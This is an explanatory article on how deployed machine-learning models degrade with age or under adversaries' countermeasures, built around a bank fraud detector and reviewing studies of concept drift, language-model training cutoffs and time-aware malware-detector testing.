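# How Deployed AI Models Fail When They Become Outdated or Face New Countermeasures

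## How a deployed model goes out of date, and how opponents defeat it

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples well. An organisation then deploys the model by using it on new cases. A deployed model can become less reliable because the world has changed since training, or because an opponent has found a way to defeat it. Forecasting models, malware detectors, game-playing programs, language models, guided weapons and the software that approves or declines card payments all face at least one of these problems.

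A bank's fraud detector will serve as a running example. It gives each payment a risk score, and the bank blocks payments that score above some threshold or sends them to an investigator. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020) lists inputs such as the time and amount of the payment, how the cardholder proved their identity, the card's credit limit, and the merchant's country and line of business. Many detectors also use a card's recent history, such as the number of payments in the last 24 hours. The bank trains the detector on past payments that investigators have marked as legitimate or fraudulent after talking to the cardholder.

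Suppose the bank trains its detector in January, and the detector catches 90 of every 100 fraudulent payments. Over the spring, some customers begin to let AI agents do their shopping. A rapid run of payments used to be a sign of fraud, because no person can start hundreds in a few seconds. But an authorised agent can, as FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* points out. FICO sells fraud-detection systems and has an interest in stressing the problem, but *Agentic Commerce*, a post on the site of the Merchant Risk Council, a trade association, also observes that some behaviour fraud teams once blocked outright is now ordinary commerce. So the detector blocks a few more honest customers each month, although nobody has attacked it.

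Then, in late June, a fraud ring tests stolen cards on purchases of different sizes and finds that payments of about $30 at pharmacies go through. The ring makes thousands of these payments, and within five days the detector's catch rate falls from 90% to 40%.

The detector is the same program in June as it was in January. Training may have set it to add a lot of risk for a fast run of payments and almost none for a small pharmacy purchase. Those weights reflect the months that the training data came from, and scoring a new payment does not change them. As Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) put it in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, "Most machine learning models are static, but the world is dynamic." The usual test before release does little to reveal this problem, because developers check the model on held-back data that normally comes from the same period as the training data. Holzinger and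 Colletti (2026) warn in *Drift Happens* that a model can do well on such a test and still fail on later data.

Some systems keep adjusting themselves. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes an Amazon system of the same name that updates the weights it gives to several risk scores whenever an order's true status becomes available. Even then, the model is out of date by however long that information takes to arrive. The important measure for all these systems is model age, the time since the model was last trained on data that was current at the time. Retraining on last year's records does not reduce it.

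### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. In the bank's case, the input *x* is everything the bank records about a payment, and the correct answer *y* is whether the payment is honest or fraudulent. The training data has a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), which describes how often each combination of *x* and *y* occurs. This distribution equals both P(*x*)·P(*y*|*x*) and P(*y*)·P(*x*|*y*), and the standard kinds of shift are changes in different factors.

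**Changed inputs**, or covariate shift, means that P(*x*) changes while P(*y*|*x*) stays the same. Lucas and Jurgovsky give the example of customers whose buying habits vary with the season while thieves behave as before. Suppose a fraud detector gets 1% of domestic payments wrong and 10% of foreign ones, because it had few foreign payments to train on. In winter, 5% of payments are foreign, and the overall error rate is 1.45%. In the holiday season, the foreign share rises to 20%, and the error rate rises to 2.8% even though the detector treats each payment as before.

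**Changed class frequencies**, also called label shift or prior shift, means that P(*y*) changes while P(*x*|*y*) stays the same. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for finding shifts in health data, gives the example of a disease that rises and falls with the seasons. The equivalent for the bank is a leak of card numbers that raises fraud from 1 payment in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, while the thieves' spending patterns stay the same. Suppose the detector flags 80% of frauds and 1% of honest payments. About 7% of the flagged payments are fraudulent before the leak, and about 29% are afterwards. A risk score that once justified a text message may now justify blocking the card, and a threshold set for the old fraud rate lets too much fraud through.

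**Concept drift** occurs when the correct answer for the same input changes over time, so P(*y*|*x*) changes. Twenty payments in ten seconds on one card used to indicate theft, but may now come from a shopping agent filling a basket. The $30 pharmacy payment was once almost surely honest and is now often fraudulent. Concept drift makes old training examples wrong, while the other two kinds of shift mostly make them unrepresentative.

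These kinds of change overlap more than their names suggest. In the card-leak example, the chance that a given payment was fraudulent also changed, although neither thieves nor customers behaved any differently. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes the general point that a change in class frequencies can alter P(*y*|*x*) too. Holzinger and Colletti add that the kinds rarely occur alone. Shopping agents, for example, change both the mix of payments and what a fast run of payments means. Terms also vary between papers, so readers have to check how each paper defines them. Webb and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution and "class drift" for a change in P(*y*|*x*).

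### Indifferent changes and countermeasures

The shopping agents and the fraud ring both caused concept drift, but they call for different responses. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the bank had deployed a different detector in January. Customers would have adopted shopping agents at the same pace, but the ring would have settled on a different trick, because it chose small pharmacy payments only after finding that this detector let them through.

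A countermeasure is a deliberate change by an opponent that makes a model fail. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes three features that set these changes apart. Only the malicious examples change, the change depends on the deployed model because the attacker studies it before trying to evade it, and the aim is always to make that model fail. The paper concludes that the model's designer has some control over which attacks are possible later.

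Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), who work at the travel site Booking.com, describe this process in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*. When the site blocks an attempt, the fraudster is likely to modify the attack and try again until something succeeds. An adaptive opponent is someone who watches the current defence and changes tactics to defeat it. They don't need to know how the detector works internally; they only need to be able to submit payments and see which ones go through. Butler and colleagues note that a typical result is that fraudulent orders tend to gather just below the threshold when a fixed rule decides which orders to investigate.

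Because opponents search for weaknesses, a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will hold up against them. Suppose a fraud ring can think of fifty ways to use a stolen card and the detector stops forty-nine of them. If the ring picked at random, one attempt in fifty would succeed. But the ring keeps whatever worked and drops the rest, so before long nearly all its attempts use the one method that gets through. Changes that no opponent causes don't tend to concentrate on a model's weak spot in this way, though they may hit it by chance.

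Countermeasures can also be harder to see. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that when fraudsters make their payments resemble legitimate ones, a detector can make wrong decisions even though the overall distribution of its inputs looks normal.

Changes that aren't aimed at a model can still make it less accurate. Tax and colleagues mention the COVID-19 pandemic, website redesigns and, less obviously, other models. If a company improves the fraud detector on its login page, a different mix of fraudsters reaches the payment page, so the company's own improvement shifts the data that the payment detector receives.

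### Gradual degradation and abrupt failure

A degradation curve plots a model's performance against its age, or against the time since a countermeasure appeared. Age suits slow changes in customer behaviour, which accumulate from the day the training data ends. But a fraud ring may attack a detector that is two days old, and age then explains very little of the drop in performance.

Gradual degradation is a decline spread over many measurement periods, with a small loss in each. In an abrupt failure, more than half of the total loss, measured from the level before the decline to the level after it, falls within one period or two consecutive ones.

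Both definitions concern performance, but much of the literature defines the same terms by how the data changes. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines an abrupt drift as one that starts and finishes at the same instant, and a gradual drift as one that takes some time. Webb and colleagues call a drift abrupt if it finishes within a maximum duration, which depends on the application. A bank cannot use either data-based definition to predict how its detector will behave, because a model can fail suddenly on data that changes smoothly.

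Under these definitions, whether a decline counts as gradual or abrupt can depend on the measurement period. Suppose the catch rate in the June attack fell by ten points a day over the last five days of the month, with the same number of frauds every day. The daily figures would be 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40%. No two neighbouring days account for more than 20 of the 50 points lost, so this is gradual degradation, though steep. The monthly figures would be 90% for May, 85% for June (twenty-five good days and five bad ones) and 40% for July. Because 45 of the 50 points are lost between the June and July figures, the same event is an abrupt failure. Anyone who calls a decline gradual or abrupt therefore needs to give the measurement interval as well.

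The same effect appears in real data. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports nine weeks of confirmed fraud in a sample of payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The count stayed between 38 and 90 a week for seven weeks, jumped to 235 in the eighth and fell to 103 in the ninth. One coordinated attack accounted for 206 of the 235. Grouped into four-week blocks, the first eight weeks total 245 and then 465, which could equally reflect a steady build-up. These figures count fraud rather than measure a detector's performance, but coarse intervals obscure the shape of a degradation curve in the same way.

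Whether a failure is called sudden or gradual also depends on how much of the system one considers. A detector either catches a single payment or misses it, and it may catch that kind of payment one day and miss it another. Suppose a vendor supplies one detector to forty banks, and a fraud ring starts attacking two more of them each week. Each bank's catch rate falls from 90% to 40% overnight when the ring reaches it, while the vendor's average across all forty falls by 2.5 points a week for twenty weeks. Both descriptions are correct. Likewise, when copies of a model run on phones, cars or missiles, a smooth decline across the fleet can hide the sudden failure of individual devices.

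The vendor's curve is smooth because of exposure, the share of a model's inputs that a given change or countermeasure affects. Webb and colleagues note that a new kind of fraud changes the right answer only for the payments it involves. If a new trick makes up 5% of fraud attempts and the catch rate on those falls from 90% to 10%, the overall catch rate drops by only four percentage points. It keeps dropping if the trick spreads. Webb and colleagues give the example of chip cards, which made new kinds of fraud possible. These became more common as more customers received the cards.

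The speed of a change does not reliably show whether it is a countermeasure. In their own work, Tax and colleagues found that fraudsters tend to shift their effort gradually towards whatever is succeeding, while a change to the website, which is not aimed at the model, often arrives all at once with a new release. Both patterns have exceptions, since companies often try a redesign on a fraction of users first, and the Coinbase attack was sudden.

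The cause of a model's decline doesn't determine whether the decline will be sudden or gradual, and the difference has a large effect on the damage. Suppose the bank faces 1,000 fraud attempts a day and needs thirty days to repair its detector. If the catch rate drops by fifty points at once, an extra 15,000 frauds get through before the repair. If it slips gradually by one point over the month, about 150 do. How suddenly a model declines depends on how fast the data changes, how exposure grows, whether an opponent is searching for weaknesses, and perhaps something about the model itself.

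The unreliable period runs from the start of a failure until a working fix is in use everywhere, and a good part of it may pass before the bank knows that anything is wrong. According to Tax and colleagues, an investigation takes minutes to days, and outside reports of fraud take days to weeks. The bank then has to build, test and install a fix, while the ring goes on buying from pharmacies.

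## Measuring how performance falls as a model ages

The bank can estimate how quickly its detector will go out of date without waiting for it to happen. It already holds several years of payment records, so it can rehearse deployments that might have taken place in the past. For example, it can train a detector as if today were 1 January 2023, and then check how that detector would have done in each later month. The full procedure is:

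1. Choose a start date and train the model only on data from before it.
2. Leave the model unchanged and test it on later data, one age at a time: a month after the start date, two months after, and so on.
3. Repeat this from many start dates, with the same amount of training data each time.
4. For each age, plot the median score across the start dates and the spread around it.

Information from after the start date can easily leak into training. If customers take six weeks to report a fraud, a detector deployed on 1 January could not have learned from most of December's frauds, even though the bank's records now mark them as fraud. Later information can also leak in through any settings that developers tune. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) criticise earlier studies for using future data to choose settings, which makes a model look more durable than it would have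 been in use.

Separating the effect of a model's age from the effect of the calendar requires more than one start date. The holiday season, for example, comes one month after a detector is deployed in November but six months after a June deployment. Every age should also use the same set of start dates. Otherwise the results for the oldest ages would come only from the earliest deployments, and the two ends of the curve would cover different periods.

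The spread matters because a median can hide many failures. Suppose the bank rehearses twenty deployments, and at eight months old, fourteen of the detectors catch 88% of fraud and six catch 40%. The median is 88%, but the 25th percentile is 40%. If only one of the twenty had failed, neither figure would show it, so plotting the individual results is useful too.

Reporting individual results also helps readers avoid misreading the curve's shape. A mean can make sudden failures look gradual, as it did across the vendor's forty banks, and a median can suggest that failures cluster around one age when they don't. Suppose twelve detectors each fall from 90% to 40% overnight, the first at one month old, the second at two months, and so on. Their median stays at 90% through month five and reaches 40% in month seven, even though only one detector fails each month.

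### The study behind "91% of models degrade"

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on a large scale in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, which they describe as the first analysis of AI "aging". Their 32 datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, next-day closing prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four hospital outpatient facilities, and next-day temperature and humidity in Basel. On each dataset they tried four standard kinds of model: ridge regression (a linear formula with a penalty on large weights), random forests and gradient boosting (which both combine many decision trees), and neural networks.

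That made 128 pairs of a model and a dataset. For each pair, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments, each with a random start date *t*₀ and a random age *dT*. They trained the model on the year of data before *t*₀, tested it on data from *dT* days later, and calculated its relative error:

E_rel(*dT*) = MSE(*t*₀ + *dT*) / MSE(*t*₀)

MSE, or mean squared error, is the average squared difference between the predictions and the true values. A relative error of 1 means the model is as accurate as it was when new, and 2 means its MSE has doubled. The researchers plotted the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of relative error against model age.

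They observed degradation in 91% of the pairs and described three main patterns. In gradual degradation, the error grew no faster than linearly with age and sometimes fell temporarily. In "explosive" degradation, a model worked well for a long time before its error rose steeply. In the third pattern, the error became more variable. The median could stay fairly low while the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles widened, so a typical deployment still performed well but any particular one was harder to rely on.

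How quickly performance falls can depend heavily on the choice of model. On one of the datasets, the neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while ridge regression, trained and tested on the same data, stayed accurate throughout. Anyone who tested only the ridge regression would have concluded that a model could safely be left running on this data.

The evidence from Vela and colleagues supports the claim that measuring how much the data has changed doesn't tell you which model will fail. From results like this, they argue for a broader but less useful claim, that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. This goes too far, because an unchanged model's expected error can vary with age only if the joint distribution of inputs and answers changes.

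The error also followed yearly cycles, even for models that predicted delays less than an hour ahead. These cycles depended partly on the training data. The error of a neural network trained on three months of weather data varied more with the seasons, and peaked higher, than that of one trained on a full year. A test that stops at six months could cover only the rising half of such a cycle, which would make the error look like steady ageing.

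The study doesn't establish that "91% of models degrade", though people sometimes summarize its main result that way. The paper gives no threshold for how much worse a model had to get to count as degraded. Elsewhere it treats a model as accurate while its relative error is below 2, but it doesn't say that the 91% uses this cutoff. The performance of some of the models stayed flat for years.

The sample is also narrow. Airports and stocks supply 26 of the 32 datasets, and so 104 of the 128 pairs. Every task involves predicting a number, whereas fraud and malware detectors sort cases into classes. The 20,000 deployments per pair also contain less information than they seem to, because a ten-year record contains only ten training years that don't overlap.

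Relative error has problems of its own. Squared error grows with the size of the quantity being predicted, so if a share price doubles while the forecasts stay 2% off, the squared error in dollars quadruples. Rising prices could therefore account for some of the apparent ageing in the stock models. The same relative error can also matter more for a model that was less accurate to begin with. The models began with an R² between 0.7 and 0.9, meaning they explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome. If the amount of variation stays the same, doubling the squared error reduces the share explained from 90% to 80%, which may be tolerable, or from 70% to 40%, which probably isn't.

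The 91% figure could also be too low, because the researchers left out datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome. They wanted to see how models age when nothing looks wrong, but deployed models can face such changes. The figure is best read as a demonstration that ageing is common enough to test for.

### Temporal drift matrices

Vela and colleagues' curves pool all the start dates. A temporal drift matrix keeps them apart. Holzinger and Colletti, whose *Drift Happens* came up earlier, define each entry as M_ij = perf(f_i, D_j), where f_i is a model trained on all data up to period *i*, and D_j is the test data from period *j*. Suppose the bank's matrix of catch rates looks like this:

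| Trained up to | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 90% | 84% | 75% |
| 2024 | 91% | 89% | 82% |
| 2025 | 90% | 90% | 86% |

Each entry on the diagonal is a detector's score on payments held back from the last period it trained on. Entries to the right of the diagonal are scores on later periods. Holzinger and Colletti define decay as the average of the diagonal entries minus the average of the entries to their right. Here the averages are 88.3% and 80.3%, so the decay is 8 percentage points.

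Each row shows how one detector performed over time. The 2023 detector lost 15 points by 2025. Each column compares detectors in the same year, which shows how much of that loss came from the detector's age. A newly trained detector catches only 86% of fraud in 2025, so 4 of the 15 points were lost because fraud became harder to catch, and retraining would recover the other 11.

Holzinger and Colletti built such matrices for three tasks. The longest-running uses 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, which a model has to label as male or female. They compared five families of image model:

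- Convolutional networks (CNNs) build up a picture from small local patterns.
- Residual networks (ResNets) are CNNs with shortcut connections between layers.
- Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) have no built-in notion of where pixels are.
- Vision transformers compare patches of the image with one another.
- Frozen encoders are networks that others had already trained on large image collections. The researchers left these unchanged and trained only a final layer on the portraits.

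The table below averages their results over the models in each family. The last column, calculated from the same figures, shows the drop in performance as a share of each family's original lead over random guessing, which scores about 50% on this task.

| Family | Accuracy when new | Accuracy on later years | Decay (points) | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs | 90.7% | 77.4% | 13.3 | 33% |
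| ResNets | 88.7% | 75.6% | 13.1 | 34% |
| MLPs | 80.0% | 69.3% | 10.7 | 36% |
| Vision transformers | 72.9% | 63.7% | 9.2 | 40% |
| Frozen encoders | 71.8% | 62.6% | 9.1 | 42% |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that fit their training period best tend to degrade fastest, because they rely on details such as hairstyles that soon change. This is true if degradation is measured in percentage points of accuracy lost. But the CNNs were still the most accurate family on later years, by a wide margin over the frozen encoders, and they lost the smallest share of their lead over guessing. A model that starts close to 50%, the accuracy of guessing, looks stable because it has little accuracy to lose. The CNNs' advantage disappeared on the most distant years, where the families' accuracy curves converged and crossed and every model ended up close to guessing.

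The other two tasks make it even harder to name a durable model family, because the most stable model on one was among the least stable on the other. On Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, models predicted the star rating from the text and were scored by their error, so lower is better. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, decayed the most, with errors rising by up to 0.128. A frozen encoder called DeBERTa-v3 decayed the least, with its error rising by 0.043. Yet one recurrent network still had a lower average error on later reviews than DeBERTa-v3, at 0.797 against 0.849. On the third task, sorting scientific abstracts by subject, most models lost about 3 points on a 100-point scale, while DeBERTa-v3 lost 6.5.

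The results also depend heavily on the start date. CNNs trained on portraits up to 1944 lost 16.7 points on later years, while those trained up to 1978 gained 5.3 points, because the 1978 portraits were harder for them than later ones. Frozen encoders had the lowest decay overall, but among models trained up to 1944 they lost the most of any family, 21.4 points. A team that simulated only one deployment could therefore have misjudged both how much performance falls and which family decays least.

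### Language models past their training cutoff

A language model's age is the time since its training cutoff, the date of the newest text it learned from. Comparing an old model with a fresh one on the same recent text isolates the effect of age. Madaan and colleagues did this with news articles. They trained one model in January 2012 and never updated it, while they updated another every month. On later articles, the old model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, was 30% higher than the updated model's.

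They also tried to make a model last longer without new data. Some methods averaged the parameters of past monthly versions, and others extrapolated the trend in those parameters. None consistently beat the latest version. The largest models in these experiments had 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the 30% figure shouldn't be applied to today's systems.

More recent work has tested larger models. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, took six open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and trained them further on web pages from after their cutoffs. They then tested the original and updated versions on questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six models improved on questions about events after the cutoff, and the average gain across all six was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the original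 and updated versions grew as the events became more recent, as we would expect if the original models were ageing.

Not all of that gain reflects the models' age, however. The updated models also improved by an average of 0.027 on questions from *before* the cutoff, which Öncel and colleagues attribute mainly to old pages that reappeared in the new data. More than half of the 0.043 gain may therefore come from additional training in general. Many answers also changed in both directions, which the averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about later events, the model with the largest gain corrected 25% of its answers and got 13% wrong that it had previously got right.

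*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes earlier experiments with FreshBench, a test built from papers, news articles and Wikipedia edits with known dates. Newer language models were more capable but often declined faster on future-oriented tasks. As with the CNNs, a model that declines faster doesn't necessarily end up worse.

To know a model's age, one has to know its cutoff, and the developer's published date can be misleading. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 whose answers nobody could have predicted beforehand. They graded each answer from 0 to 2, put the grades in order of the event's date, and used an algorithm to find the dates at which the average shifted. Three models from 2025 gave three different pictures:

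- xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024. Its score then fell sharply, while the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%. This matched the cutoff that xAI had published.
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its published cutoff of January 2025 was accurate, but its coverage had thinned out almost two years earlier.
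- OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, although its published cutoff was July 2024. It still attempted about two-thirds of the later questions.

A model can be wrong about its own training cutoff, so asking it is no substitute for testing. Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. The testing method has a limitation, because its algorithm looks for sudden shifts in the average score and would also describe a gradual decline as a series of steps. The final collapse in Claude Sonnet 4's score is too large to explain this way, but the smaller drop in 2023 might have been more gradual than it appears.

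In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Across the models, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text than well-established ones. If so, a language model is already weak on the last few years before its cutoff when it is released.

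*HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models that check whether citations are real. Even a model with a cutoff of June 2025 did very badly on real papers from 2024 and 2025, flagging them as fake. In the same study, changing only the wording of the prompt moved the rate of false alarms by 10 to 37 percentage points. A team that rewrites its test prompt between measurements could easily mistake the effect of the new wording for ageing.

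A wrong answer about the present doesn't always mean the model is outdated, because it may never have learned the earlier answer. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two cases by collecting the full list of people who have held a post. An answer that names a former football coach was once right, but one that names someone who never had the job is made up. Newer data may fix the first kind of error, but there is less reason to expect it to fix the second.

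All these tests concentrate on facts that change, so they show a much steeper decline than most users would notice. Overall accuracy falls more slowly when few inputs are affected, as it did for the bank. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when they depend on facts from before its cutoff, and 10% when they depend on newer facts. If the share of users' questions that depend on newer facts grows by one percentage point a month, overall accuracy falls by 0.8 points a month.

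### Fair tests for malware detectors

Research on Android malware shows that a test can be very misleading if it ignores time. Researchers had published detectors with reported F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged apps that are really malicious, with recall, the share of malicious apps that the detector flags, and a perfect detector scores 1.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-tested some of these detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. The usual test, ten-fold cross-validation, shuffles all the apps, splits them into ten parts, and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Shuffling means a detector can be trained on malware from 2016 and tested on malware from 2014. Malware also comes in families of close variants, and a detector trained on one member of a family will probably recognise the rest, but a deployed detector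 can't be trained on families that don't exist yet.

Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a fair test:

1. **Every training app must be older than every test app.**
2. **The malicious and harmless apps must come from the same period.** If the harmless apps are all newer, a detector can do well by checking whether an app uses recent Android functions, without learning anything about malware.
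3. **The test set must contain a realistic share of malware.** For Android, they estimated this at about 10%.

Under these rules, a detector called Drebin, trained on data from 2014 and tested on data from the next two years, scored 0.58, down from 0.91 in cross-validation. Another detector, MaMaDroid, scored 0.32, down from 0.83.

Breaking the third rule can inflate a model's score. When Pendlebury and colleagues kept the dates in the right order but made 90% of both the training and test apps malicious, MaMaDroid scored 0.96. A program that labelled *every* app malicious would have scored 0.95 on the same test, because its recall would be perfect and its precision would be 90%.

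To compare detectors over a whole test period, the paper introduces a score called area under time, or AUT. For a measure *f* such as F1, with values at *N* successive test periods:

AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(x_k) + *f*(x_k+1)] / 2, summing from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

AUT averages each pair of neighbouring scores, then takes the mean of those averages. A detector that stayed perfect throughout would have an AUT of 1.

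AUT is convenient for ranking detectors, but it doesn't measure the shape of the decline. Suppose one detector's monthly scores are 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, so its AUT is 0.75. Another detector scores 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.00. Its averages are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.45, so its AUT is also 0.75. The first detector's owner would see the score start to fall two months before its lowest point, but the second's owner would have no warning before it failed completely in the fourth month.

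The tie also depends on when the test ends. AUT gives the first and last months half the weight of the others, so a collapse in the final month counts for less than it should. If the test ran one more month, and the first detector slipped to 0.50 while the second stayed at zero, their scores would be 0.70 and 0.56.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) found this problem in real detectors in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study. They tested Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same information about each app, on four years of later apps. The two had almost identical AUTs, 0.50 and 0.49, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 in cross-validation. But the overall score of 0.50 shows very little of how Drebin's performance changed over time. When they calculated AUT separately for each three-month window, Drebin began at 0.75, fell to 0.31 early in the third year, recovered to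 0.55 late in the fourth, and ended at 0.14.

The shorter windows also overturned the earlier finding that the neural network, DeepDrebin, appeared more durable. Its AUT was higher over the first two years, at 0.64 against 0.61, but lower over the next two, at 0.36 against 0.39.

Android seems to be a hard case. A detector for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months. One for PDF files had an AUT of 0.97, but over only ten weeks, which may be too short for much to change. These tests all used malware that people happened to collect, and an attacker who sets out to beat one particular detector can reduce its performance far more.

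Shorter measurement periods show the decline in more detail, but they also make each score noisier. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 apps per period as a rule of thumb. If 10% are malicious, the detector's recall is calculated from about 100 apps, and a detector that catches half of all malware would often score anywhere from 40% to 60% in a given month by chance. A ten-point fall from one month to the next may therefore be noise, but chance would not explain a fall from 90% to zero.

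## Judging whether the fall will be gradual or abrupt

The bank's rehearsals show how its detectors performed during past changes, but the next change may arrive faster or affect more payments at once. To judge whether performance will fall gradually or abruptly, the bank has to look at what causes each kind of decline.

### Speed and exposure

A natural first guess is that slow changes cause slow declines. Fernández-Narro and colleagues tell users of health data that a gradual shift, such as an ageing population, brings a gradual loss of performance that may go unnoticed until someone revises the model.

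Models decline at different speeds, but an average rate doesn't show whether the loss came evenly or in a single month. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that on one dataset, malware detectors declined in all 80 training runs, by 0.67 to 1.61 percentage points a month. On some older datasets, performance stayed flat or improved. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) reports a faster decline in classifiers of encrypted internet traffic, whose F1 scores fell from about 0.90 to 0.69 in 35 weeks.

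Exposure can make even a near-total failure look gradual. As an illustration, take a model that gets 95% of ordinary inputs right, but only 10% of those on which an opponent uses a new countermeasure. If *e* is the exposure, written as a fraction, then:

overall accuracy = 95% × (1 − *e*) + 10% × *e*

If the countermeasure spreads to another 5% of inputs each month, overall accuracy falls by 4.25 points a month, from 95% to 10% over twenty months. If everyone adopts it in the same week, accuracy falls by the same amount within that week. In both cases, the model fails on nine in ten of the affected inputs from the first day.

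Imitation produces a curve between these extremes. If every user of the trick teaches one more person each month, exposure doubles monthly and could go from 1% to 64% in six months. Monthly accuracy would be 94, 93, 92, 88, 81, 68 and 41%. About half of the loss comes in the last month, although the trick never improved. The bank therefore needs to know how thieves would get hold of a new trick. One that takes skill will probably spread slowly, while one packaged as software can reach every thief at once.

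A model can also have a weakness that goes unnoticed because few inputs expose it. *EMBER2024* (2025) tested a malware detector on files that appeared one to twelve weeks after its training data ended. The detector caught 94% of the malware while flagging 1% of harmless files. On 2,709 malicious files from families it had never seen, its PR AUC (a summary of precision and recall on which 1 is perfect) was 0.90, compared with 0.997 on the full test set. Part of that gap arose because malware made up less than 1% of the new-family test, and precision drops when malware is rare. On a separate set of files that antivirus products had at first missed, the score was 0.57. If criminals switched to files like these, the detector's average performance could fall quickly.

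New families explain only part of the decline, however. *AndroTruth* (2025) found that models also became worse at naming the family of newer malware when the training data already included that family.

### How close inputs lie to the decision boundary

On the same data, the accuracy of Vela and colleagues' neural network fell steeply while their ridge regression stayed accurate, so how abruptly accuracy falls must also depend on the model. One reason is that the data can change a lot before a classifier's answers do.

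Most classifiers, like the bank's detector, compare a score with a threshold. The inputs that score exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary. An input's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold, positive if the model's answer is right and negative if it is wrong. If the margin shrinks from 3 to 0.1, the answer is still correct, so accuracy doesn't change.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Margins follow a bell curve with an average of 3 units, and the average shrinks by 0.5 units a month. The spread *s* is the standard deviation of the margins. The error rate after *t* months is the share of margins below zero:

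error(*t*) = Φ((0.5*t* − 3) / *s*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The table compares a spread of 1 with a spread of 0.3.

| Month | Average margin | Error with spread 1 | Error with spread 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 16% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 31% | 5% |
| 6 | 0.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | −0.5 | 69% | 95% |
| 8 | −1.0 | 84% | nearly 100% |

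The average margin shrinks at the same steady rate in both cases. With a spread of 1, the inputs closest to the boundary fail early, and the error never rises by more than about 19 points in a month. With a spread of 0.3, the inputs are so alike that they reach the boundary almost together. The model looks nearly perfect a month before the collapse begins, and then the error rises by 45 points in each of two consecutive months.

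Real scores drift in this way. In *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022), Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues followed the Android detector Drebin for two years after its training data ended. Drebin labels an app as malware if its score is zero or more. Harmless apps kept roughly the same average score, but the average for malware fell towards zero and dropped below it after ten months. Recall began at 76%, fell to 29% by month 16, and later partly recovered.

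Since Drebin missed almost a quarter of the malware at the start, the malware's scores must have been widely spread compared with their average distance from the boundary. Under the bell-curve model, a spread that wide leads to an early and drawn-out decline. A detector that initially caught 99.9% of the malware could have declined with far less warning.

Wide margins offer much less protection against an opponent, who can search for the few inputs with small margins and send only those. Even Go programs that far outplay human professionals lose to opponents who search for the programs' weaknesses.

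### How much a shift in the data can do

There is a mathematical limit on how much a fixed model's error can change, and it depends on how much the data changes. The usual measure for this is total variation distance. For any set of cases *A*, such as "foreign payments over $500 that are fraudulent", one can compare its share of the old data, P(*A*), with its share of the new data, Q(*A*). The total variation distance is the largest such difference over all possible sets:

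TV(P, Q) = max over *A* of |P(*A*) − Q(*A*)|

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. One of the possible sets contains exactly the cases that the model gets wrong. The model is fixed, so this set stays the same, and its share of the data is the error rate. The error rate therefore can't change by more than the largest difference over all sets:

|new error − old error| ≤ TV(P, Q)

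The distributions have to include the correct labels as well as the inputs, or the bound would miss concept drift.

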